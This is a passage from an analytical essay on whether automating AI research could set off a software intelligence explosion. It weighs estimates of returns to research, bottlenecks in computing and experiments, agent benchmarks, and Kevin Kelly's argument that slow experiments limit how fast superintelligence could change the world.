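The loop that Naam considers too weak is also the most specific mechanism that defenders now offer for Links 2 and 3. In this loop, AI systems take over AI research and find better software, which lets the same chips do more research and improve the software further. The loop needs no new hardware, so it avoids the years that Thorstad expects companies to need to build mines, power stations and chip factories.

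Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that such a loop could bring extremely fast progress without additional chips. Their paper comes from Forethought, which also split Good's single loop into three, and it covers only the software loop.

### How the loop closes

The argument has four steps:

1. A company trains a model that can do everything its AI researchers do, from choosing questions and designing experiments to writing the code and interpreting the results.
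2. It runs many copies of the model on the chips it already has.
3. The copies find better algorithms, so the company needs less computing for the same result.
4. The chips can now run more copies, or a more capable model, and this larger research force goes back to step 3.

Step 1 requires human-level ability only in AI research. The rest of the loop would then take machines past the human level (Link 2) and, under some conditions, shorten the time between successive advances (Link 3).

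Software efficiency is the quantity that grows. If a company needs half as much computing to train and run a model of a given ability, its software is twice as efficient. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Kaplan's remark that recent gains have come mostly from algorithmic progress also suggests that it is sensible to look for a feedback loop in software.

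A small part of the loop already worked in 2025. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on language models, found algorithms that cut the training time of such models by 1 percent, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale.

This account answers the weaker form of the objection to Vinge, that nobody had stated a mechanism. Critics can now dispute specific quantities in it. The two most important are how quickly discoveries get harder to make and how much research depends on experiments that have to be run on chips.

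### The parameter r

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to grow fourfold to double efficiency.

In general, one doubling of efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Under full automation, software that is twice as efficient also lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. The time per doubling changes by the first factor divided by the second:

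2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 0.89 times as long and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long, so progress slows even though machines do all the work. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 100 days:

| r | Time for each doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
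|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times the last | 35 days | 1.7 years |
| 1 | same as the last | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times the last | about 4 years | about 15 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Even the accelerating case takes most of two years to get there, so an r slightly above 1 produces Vinge's hundred-hour takeoff only if the first doubling is very short. The slowing case gets there in fifteen years, which could still be a soft takeoff.

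The same formula fits the three cases of Hanson's engineer. The value of r is 0.5 when each step is 2 percent harder than the last, 1 when it is 1 percent harder, and infinite when difficulty never rises. If every generation takes the same time, Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to the claim that r never falls below 1.

Moore's law shows why full automation matters. In the figures Thorstad took from Bloom and colleagues, each doubling of chip capacity required about 14 percent more research than the one before, which implies an r of a little over 5. Although this is far above 1, the doublings kept a steady pace because better chips did not themselves do the research. Naam's example of Intel therefore shows what happens when research still depends on people, but it is little evidence of what a high r would do under full automation.

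### What the estimates of r rest on

Eth and Davidson examined evidence on how much past research effort had improved AI algorithms. They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, meaning r could be above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden built a more detailed model that also includes the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. But both papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence.

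Whitfill and Wu read the evidence more cautiously. They rely on a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and describe its findings as imperfect and mixed across fields. They treat returns high enough for an explosion as only a possibility.

These economists calculate r from two other numbers, λ and φ, using the formula r = λ / (1 − φ). λ measures how much research speeds up when more people work at once. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers partly repeat one another's work. φ measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 0.5, once software is four times as efficient, the same staff makes absolute gains twice as fast, but the percentage rate of improvement is half what it was. These two values give an r of 1.2. When λ is below 1, the pace differs a little from the table above, but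 the dividing line is still r = 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated their counterpart of r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works as long as progress is steady. They took efficiency to triple every year and assumed that research effort did too, since the leading companies' staff had grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Equal growth rates give a value of 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

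That precision is an accident of round numbers. The same paper lists other estimates of yearly efficiency growth, and each leads to a different r if research effort still triples:

| Estimate of yearly growth in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all methods together) | 1.1 |
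| 10-fold (all methods together) | 2.1 |

Uncertainty about this one input alone means that r could imply anything from a clear slowdown to a rapid explosion. Research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing faster than threefold a year and software is not improving any faster, r is lower than these figures suggest.

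### Research needs experiments

AI researchers rarely know in advance whether an idea will work, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the results. If a million automated researchers shared the chips of a thousand, each would get a thousandth as much computing power, and most would spend their time waiting to run experiments. If thought and computing can't substitute for each other, the loop stalls at step 3, whatever the value of r.

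Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. If firms respond by using 2 percent more computing per employee, the elasticity is 2. If they keep the same mix, it is zero. A taxi company's elasticity between drivers and cars is close to zero, because a second driver in the same car carries no more passengers.

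The dividing line is again an elasticity of 1. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of thought and computing, weighted equally. If the elasticity is 2, a hundred times as much thought produces about 30 times as much research, and there is no ceiling. If it is 0.5, the same increase does not quite double the research, and even unlimited thought could only double it. In the first case, an explosion depends on r. In the second, it requires φ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible because people could then have started an explosion without AI.

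The study used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from company accounts and job postings, and computing prices from the cost of renting chips. The study then estimated how firms changed the amount of computing per employee as wages rose relative to the price of computing. The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and labor was 2.58, which would allow the feedback loop to continue.

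Their second version replaced raw computing with the number of experiments a firm could run at nearly the scale of its largest model, since a company whose best model is ten times larger may need experiments ten times larger to learn anything useful about it. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that, as with the taxi company, neither input can replace the other.

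The two versions give different results because they use different prices, which moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Raw computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and firms spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if they were replacing an expensive input with a cheap one. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, firms spent a growing share on an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

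Neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues put OpenAI's ratio that year closer to nine to one in favour of experiments. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently.

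The data also come from a period when people did essentially all the thinking. In the proposed loop, thought would become thousands of times more plentiful relative to chips, far beyond anything these firms experienced. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

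### Ways around the shortage of chips

Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around the need for compute-heavy experiments. Better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them as software improves. This answers the first version of Whitfill and Wu's model well, but not the second. In the second, more efficient software also raises the effective scale of the largest models by the same factor, so the number of experiments the chips can run at that scale stays the same.

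Researchers can also learn from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full scale predict what will happen in a large model, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that this changes their conclusion only if AI researchers get better at such predictions than people are. A constant advantage speeds up research once but leaves the bottleneck in place.

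Training takes time as well as chips. Eth and Davidson note that companies need months to train a system from scratch, which limits how far Ord's generation time can shrink. More efficient software could shorten training runs, but any efficiency gain used to save time can't also be used to improve the model. With software that is twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time.

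Another objection is that better algorithms may help much less without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that recent algorithmic improvements have helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, an improvement would be useful only if the computing power used for training also grew. Automated researchers could then discover better algorithms that their company had too few chips to exploit, and progress would stop. One possible reply, which Cunningham and colleagues also discuss, is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because their employers were building ever larger ones, and that with a fixed number of chips they would have looked for other kinds.

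People can become a bottleneck too, if machines learn to do most research tasks but not all of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for the ceiling when tasks can't easily replace one another. With human labour L, an automated share α and an elasticity σ below 1, research capacity can never exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

however much computing the company has. If σ is 0.5 and machines do 90 percent of the tasks, the ceiling is 100 times what the people could do alone. At 99 percent it is 10,000 times. If the tasks can't replace one another at all, σ is zero and 90 percent automation gives a factor of ten, the same as in Thorstad's example of the ten-hour process. The last few tasks therefore matter a great deal, but a laboratory could speed up enormously before it reached the ceiling.

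### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how far coding agents have taken over the company's own research. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long they would probably take a person, then estimated how often agents completed them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

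| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| Four to eight hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

These are real tasks from a leading AI company, so they are better evidence about the loop than an artificial test. The rise within seven months is also steep. But the task lengths and success rates are OpenAI's own estimates, and part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to give to agents.

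A closed loop would need far higher rates. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row, and a failure in any of them ruins the result, agents with a 46 percent chance of success on each task would complete about 2 percent of projects. At 90 percent, they would complete 59 percent. Agents would do better if they retried failed tasks, but this requires a person or a system to detect the failures.

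Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of those involving writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. That software helps determine how many copies of a model a given set of chips can run, so the agents are still weak at one of the jobs step 4 depends on. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day, and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

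When OpenAI published an earlier set of figures in September, sceptics questioned what they meant. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objected that OpenAI had reported 3.1 times as much agent running time without showing that this produced 3.1 times as much science. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than ever before, but they also had much more computing power. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The Rundown AI added that the success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents failed at many of those, the true success rates were lower.

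OpenAI's figures therefore show that machines do a large and growing part of the work in step 3. They don't show how much this work improves the next model, which determines whether the loop closes.

### Choosing the right experiment

If chips are scarce, an AI researcher can help by making better use of them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this ability in *TasteVal*. They call it experimental research taste, and it consists of designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. It bears directly on the compute objection because a researcher who needs half as many hours of experiments to reach the same result has in effect doubled the company's chips.

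They wrote eight new research problems and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. They also published a sample problem that they did not use. In it, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) from about 5 billion tokens of messy web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible.

The model under test described each experiment to a second AI system, which wrote all the code, ran the experiment on a single chip, and reported the results. The second system was the same in every run. This setup kept skill at choosing experiments separate from skill at programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

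For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts used the same coding system as the models, under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. If a model took 20 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40, it counted as twice as efficient.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $280 per attempt, while an expert's attempt cost about $9,100. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

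The final scores improved much more slowly. Models' performance after all 40 hours, relative to the experts, doubled only every 14.6 months, and this rate had not accelerated. So models quickly got faster at matching a good expert's results, but the margin by which they surpassed those results grew slowly. A self-improving system has to keep surpassing what anyone has achieved before, so the slower trend may be the better guide to Link 3.

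Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had new ideas by using another model to sort 540 final submissions by originality. Every component of those submissions already existed in the literature, as did every component of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, so this result does not count against the models in particular. Most people and most of the better models succeeded by combining known methods. The test therefore provides no evidence that machines can find the fundamentally better ideas that Max More thought Link 2 would require.

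The problems were also tidier than real research. Each came with a quick and reliable score, whereas researchers at the frontier often have to work out what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The models also judged chance variation poorly. The best human experts repeated runs to see how much the results varied by chance, and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did this. The test also did not cover choosing which problems to work on.

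One result bears on the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Claude Opus 5.0, an older model, needed less chip time to reach the same score when it spent more time thinking between experiments. At the highest of four effort levels, it was 1.38 times as efficient as at the next highest, at about 50 percent higher total cost, though the uncertainty range includes no improvement. The general pattern across the four levels suggests that thinking can replace some computing, at least on small problems, but it doesn't show that this would continue with a thousand times as much thinking.

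### How strong the loop is now

The formula with r assumes that machines do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the present loop, in which people still do much of the research, by multiplying three quantities: the effect of research on software, the effect of better software on models, and the effect of better models on the amount of research. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without growth in staff or chips.

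They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. In their data, a doubling of software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if a model that scores 4.5 points higher doubles the company's total research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

The evidence falls short of that. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's public models gained 16 points. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold increase over 16 points is only about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, a 4.5-point gain would raise research by 48 percent instead of 100.

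Technical workers whom METR surveyed reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Using these figures instead of the engineers' lowers the strength of the loop from about 0.56 to between 0.14 and 0.28. That is close to Naam's implied estimate of 0.1 to 0.2, which is based on the same model. Much of the gap between the two estimates could therefore come from how far one trusts people's reports of their own productivity.

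Both are averages over a period in which models changed a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues think research has become more responsive to better models, so their calculation doesn't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future. They also warn of growth spurts, which end when the parts of the software that AI can't improve become the bottleneck, or when the parts it can improve reach their limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

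TasteVal adds an effect that this calculation left out, which is that better models also waste fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that experimental efficiency doubles with every 4.6 points on the same index, almost exactly the rate the loop needs. They calculate that in a fully automated laboratory, the loop would sustain itself across most of the plausible range for the remaining unknown, which is how much making AI researchers smarter is worth compared with adding more of them.

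Jaffe and Sherburn also put their figure into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which improvements in research taste alone can set off a runaway. The share of simulations with such a runaway rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call both exercises naive extrapolations, which assume that the recent trend continues and that results from small problems on one chip carry over to research that uses thousands of chips.

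AI progress has sped up, but that alone doesn't show why. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in the index to April 2024, before agents could do much research. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People developed these models, so progress can nearly double in speed without a closed loop.

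METR tried to separate the causes of the recent speed-up at Anthropic and attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. According to Globaia, METR's figure of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The speed-up came mainly from AI that helped researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though staff saw "signs of life". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, so METR's researchers may find the next stage harder to follow.

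The result of Jaffe and Sherburn's calculation depends on whether AI fully automates research or only assists people. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions about smarter AI researchers, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the budget.

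## From superintelligence to a changed world: Kelly's objection

Link 4 is the step from building machines far more intelligent than any person to a rapid transformation of the world. Max More doubted this step in 1998, because a superintelligence would still need money and the cooperation of slower people and institutions. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, had a more basic reason for doubt. Most discoveries depend on experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner.

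### Thinkism

Kelly posted *Thinkism* on his blog, The Technium, in late 2008. He accepted more of the Singularity thesis than many critics do. He saw nothing to prevent people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one, and he thought it might well happen before 2045. He then imagined people recognising the first such machine on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and argued that "not much" would happen the next day.

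Kelly contrasted this with a story enthusiasts told, in which the machine takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and learns to design artificial proteins in a few hours more. It emails orders to laboratories that make such molecules, receives the products by courier two days later, and has them mixed to form a tiny device that can build more advanced devices.

Kelly called the assumption behind this story "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. One of his examples was cancer. Scientists don't know enough about how cells work to deduce a cure from the published research, so a machine that had read all of it would still need new experiments, many of which take months or years because they depend on how fast cells grow. He also argued that no machine could study past reactor experiments and have nuclear fusion working a day later, and that physicists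 a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider.

The history of physics partly supports Kelly. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964, but physicists could not confirm it until 2012, after building a collider 27 kilometres around. Engineers finished the main design of the experimental fusion reactor ITER in 2001, and its managers now expect research to begin in 2034, though politics caused some of that delay. But Kelly's claim about the collider is too strong. Albert Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity explained results that physicists already had. More intelligence can therefore produce discoveries from old data, although nobody knows how many are left to make.

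Part of the enthusiasts' story has since come true. AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, and laboratories make proteins to order, but no self-building nanotechnology followed within days or even years. This is only weak evidence for Kelly, because a superintelligence might work out the remaining steps.

In a 2017 essay, Kelly listed thinkism among five assumptions that he considered unsupported, along with the ideas that intelligence is a single scale and that it has no limit. He also argued that simulations can't replace experiments. A simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, so researchers have to check it against reality. A simulation of every molecule in a human body, he argued, would run more slowly than the body.

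Calculations can often leave out details without harm. Astronomers know from long observation that the weather on Earth and the craters on the Moon make almost no difference to an eclipse's timing, so they can calculate in seconds when one will happen centuries from now. Nobody yet knows which details of a human cell a drug researcher can safely ignore, and finding out will take experiments.

Kelly also applied his argument to AI, writing that thinking about intelligence would not be enough to create smarter minds because inventors also need data, experiments, and trial and error. AI companies need computing power to run experiments, which supports his argument. But many AI experiments take hours or days, while testing whether a treatment slows human ageing could take decades. Kelly's objection is therefore stronger against Link 4 than against Link 3. He ended the essay by conceding that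 he could be wrong.

### Faster and better-chosen experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post in reply to Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments but denies that they have to go at today's pace. It suggests speeding them up by running each one faster, using less material, running many at once, and choosing more useful ones. One robotic system, for example, tested 1,536 compounds at the same time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

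The post also argues that people have often had everything they needed for a discovery but failed to make it. The ancient Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight took place in 1783. People were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, yet nobody described cells seen through a microscope until 1665. A greater intelligence might have noticed these possibilities much sooner.

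The post's example of rapid progress is the Second World War, when jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all appeared within six years. It estimates that innovation was three to four times faster than before the war, but calls the figure subjective. The estimate is generous, since the first jet aircraft flew five days before the war began. Even a fourfold speed-up would only fit forty years of progress into ten.

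Running experiments in parallel helps less when each depends on the one before. Suppose each test exposes living cells to a compound for three days. A robot can test 1,536 compounds in that time. But if chemists need ten rounds, each designed from the results of the last, the work will take at least thirty days no matter how many robots they have. To finish sooner, they have to choose experiments well enough to need fewer rounds.

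*Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover, but it gives no evidence for a hundredfold advantage. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test of AI research, the best model was 2.3 times as efficient with experiments as the best human expert, though that advantage may grow.

### Amodei's estimate

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who worked in biology before he turned to AI, gave the most detailed reply to Kelly's kind of objection in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He rejected the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. He also rejected the idea that such intelligence would add very little.

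He proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps with a given task when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. In biology, he thought, intelligence would at first be limited by shortages of good data, slow experiments, the complexity of living things, and the rules for testing on people. He expected machines to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by developing cell tests to replace animal tests.

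Amodei estimated that powerful AI, which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. His reasoning was that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thought that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for these reasons:

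- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill is more important than luck or long series of experiments.
- Scientists could have made many of them years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
- Many began as small projects that nobody considered promising, so money was not the main constraint.
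- Most don't depend on one another, so researchers can work on many at the same time.

He was open to an even larger gain, perhaps 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one. These views are compatible because doing many things at once doesn't make each of them faster. If a discovery takes eight rounds of experiments, each lasting three months and building on the last, it takes at least two years. A thousand teams of machines could make a thousand such discoveries in those two years, but they wouldn't have completed any by the end of the first.

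The weakest part of this reasoning is the claim about missed opportunities. CRISPR looks like an obvious opportunity only in hindsight. A biologist in 1990 could not have investigated all of the thousands of equally obscure features of bacteria, most of which would have yielded nothing useful. A more intelligent researcher might have chosen better among them, but nobody knows by how much. Amodei called his predictions guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI.

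Other critics think Amodei expects too little. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, objected that he seems to assume machines will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years. Amodei thought AI would probably help build better AI, but he expected diminishing returns to limit the effect. His estimate therefore depends on a judgment about Link 3 as well as Link 4. But in the example above, smarter machines would save time only if they needed fewer than eight rounds.

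### A new drug from design to approval

The drug rentosertib shows how much of the work can be shortened by thinking. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. On 9 September 2026, the company dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

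| Stage | Approximate time for rentosertib | What better thinking could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing the molecule | 18 months | Nearly all of it |
| Tests in cells, animals and healthy volunteers | 2 years | The number of tests, but not the time a body takes to react |
| First trial in patients | 18 months | The number of patients, if the drug works better |
| Preparing the final trial | 2 years | The planning, but not necessarily the wait for money and permission |
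| Final trial and approval | 3 to 4 years expected | The number of patients and the paperwork, but not the follow-up |

The whole process will take a little over ten years. Even if AI had finished the first stage in an afternoon, the process would still take about nine years.

AI is already speeding up that stage. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that the company's models designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets. Specialists used to need weeks or months for each target. Depending on the setup, 22 to 35 percent of the individual designs worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15 percent. Better designs should mean fewer failures in the laboratory, but a protein that binds to its target is still a long way from a safe medicine.

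The trials take time because even a promising result may be due to chance. In rentosertib's first trial in patients, which lasted twelve weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 in patients who took a placebo. But each group had fewer than twenty patients, too few to be sure that the drug caused the difference.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Weaker drugs do need larger trials. A standard rule is that a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. That means about 400 patients per group if d is 0.2, but only 25 if d is 0.8. A machine that designed much better drugs would therefore reduce the time spent recruiting patients.

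It would not shorten everything. Final trials for this disease usually follow each patient for about a year, because the scarring progresses slowly. Safety testing also requires many patients. If a drug harms one person in a thousand, researchers have to give it to about 3,000 people for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. They could avoid this only if they could predict the harm reliably, and they would first have to test those predictions.

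Covid vaccines show how fast the process can go. Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all the time in between, even though governments were spending freely and the vaccine worked very well. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved such vaccines in about two months, and he expects that an excellent drug could go through the whole process in about a year. If he is right, a ten-year process could shrink to one or two years and machines could develop many drugs at once, which would transform medicine within a decade, though not within a week.

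### Where scientists find the delay

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and several other universities, give some evidence in *AI in Science* on where research now gets stuck. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

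Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. Hall notes that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

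These savings fall far short of Amodei's tenfold acceleration. If a scientist who works 45 hours a week saves seven, she can do her old work in 38 hours and take on about 18 percent more. If she spends a quarter of the saved time checking, the gain falls to about 13 percent. The survey covers today's tools, not the machines Amodei has in mind, but the growing backlogs are what we would expect if Kelly is right.

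A long backlog of untested ideas doesn't by itself mean that science is losing discoveries, because the ideas may be poor. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that the study had not examined their quality, though he suspected that many were worth considering. He also expected AI to help scientists choose among them. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 hypotheses a year and one in fifty is right. It will make two discoveries a year, even if it has ten times as many hypotheses of the same quality to choose from. But if AI can pick out hypotheses of which one in ten is right, the same laboratory will make ten discoveries a year.

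Several other researchers see this as the main opportunity. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that where physical experiments limit the speed of research, AI can still compare earlier results with competing hypotheses to improve the design of the next experiment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes that machines choose what to investigate by weighing how plausible an idea is, what a test would cost, and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. Better choices make each experiment more valuable, but experiments are still necessary.

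Progress came much faster in fields where checking is quick. A computer can check a formal proof, so mathematicians don't have to wait for a laboratory to confirm an AI result. Programmers can run automatic tests on new code in minutes. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can complete the whole cycle of research on a computer, though they still need computing power and good data. By contrast, Hall reports that the Stanford data scientist James Zou thinks automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, while experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

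*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98 percent of the researchers surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so they were likely to be enthusiasts. The paper also warns that gains in some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

### Invention and adoption

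A discovery changes little until people use it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They expect large changes, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. But they reject a fast takeoff and consider the usual descriptions of superintelligence incoherent.

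*AI as Normal Technology* separates several steps that people often treat as one. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank use programming as an example. Language models are the invention, and a code editor built around one is a product. Early adopters use such products to create simple apps. Full adaptation, in which people have software tailored to their own needs, comes later. Each step has its own speed limit, and a better model mostly affects the first.

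The electrification of factories shows why the last step can be slow. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, and a little over half by 1920. Many owners began by replacing a central steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building.

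Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered the objection that AI is spreading unusually fast by arguing that making a product available to hundreds of millions of people doesn't mean they will use it well. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. They also pointed out that American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious to everyone.

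Codreanu and colleagues' survey doesn't fit this picture perfectly. Scientists adopted AI quickly, but many were then held up by laboratory work. In science, then, Kelly's explanation seems to account for the delay better than slow adoption does. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about hospitals, courts and government offices, where laws and long-established procedures govern most of the work.

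A defender of Vinge could reply that superhuman machines would not have to wait for old institutions to adapt. In 1900 factory owners needed years to learn how to use electricity, but machines could redesign a company themselves, or start a new one with no old habits to change. Competition would then put pressure on everyone else, as Vinge argued in 1993. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI "are (and should be)" external to the machines, so self-improvement will not remove them. A company run by machines would still need permits, land, customers and electricity. But the words "should be" make this partly a recommendation. If governments waive the rules, perhaps because they fear falling behind a rival, some of the limits will disappear.

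In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't overcome external bottlenecks. Narayanan has since left more room for an exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers in July that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and he named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

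### Growth and the weakest link

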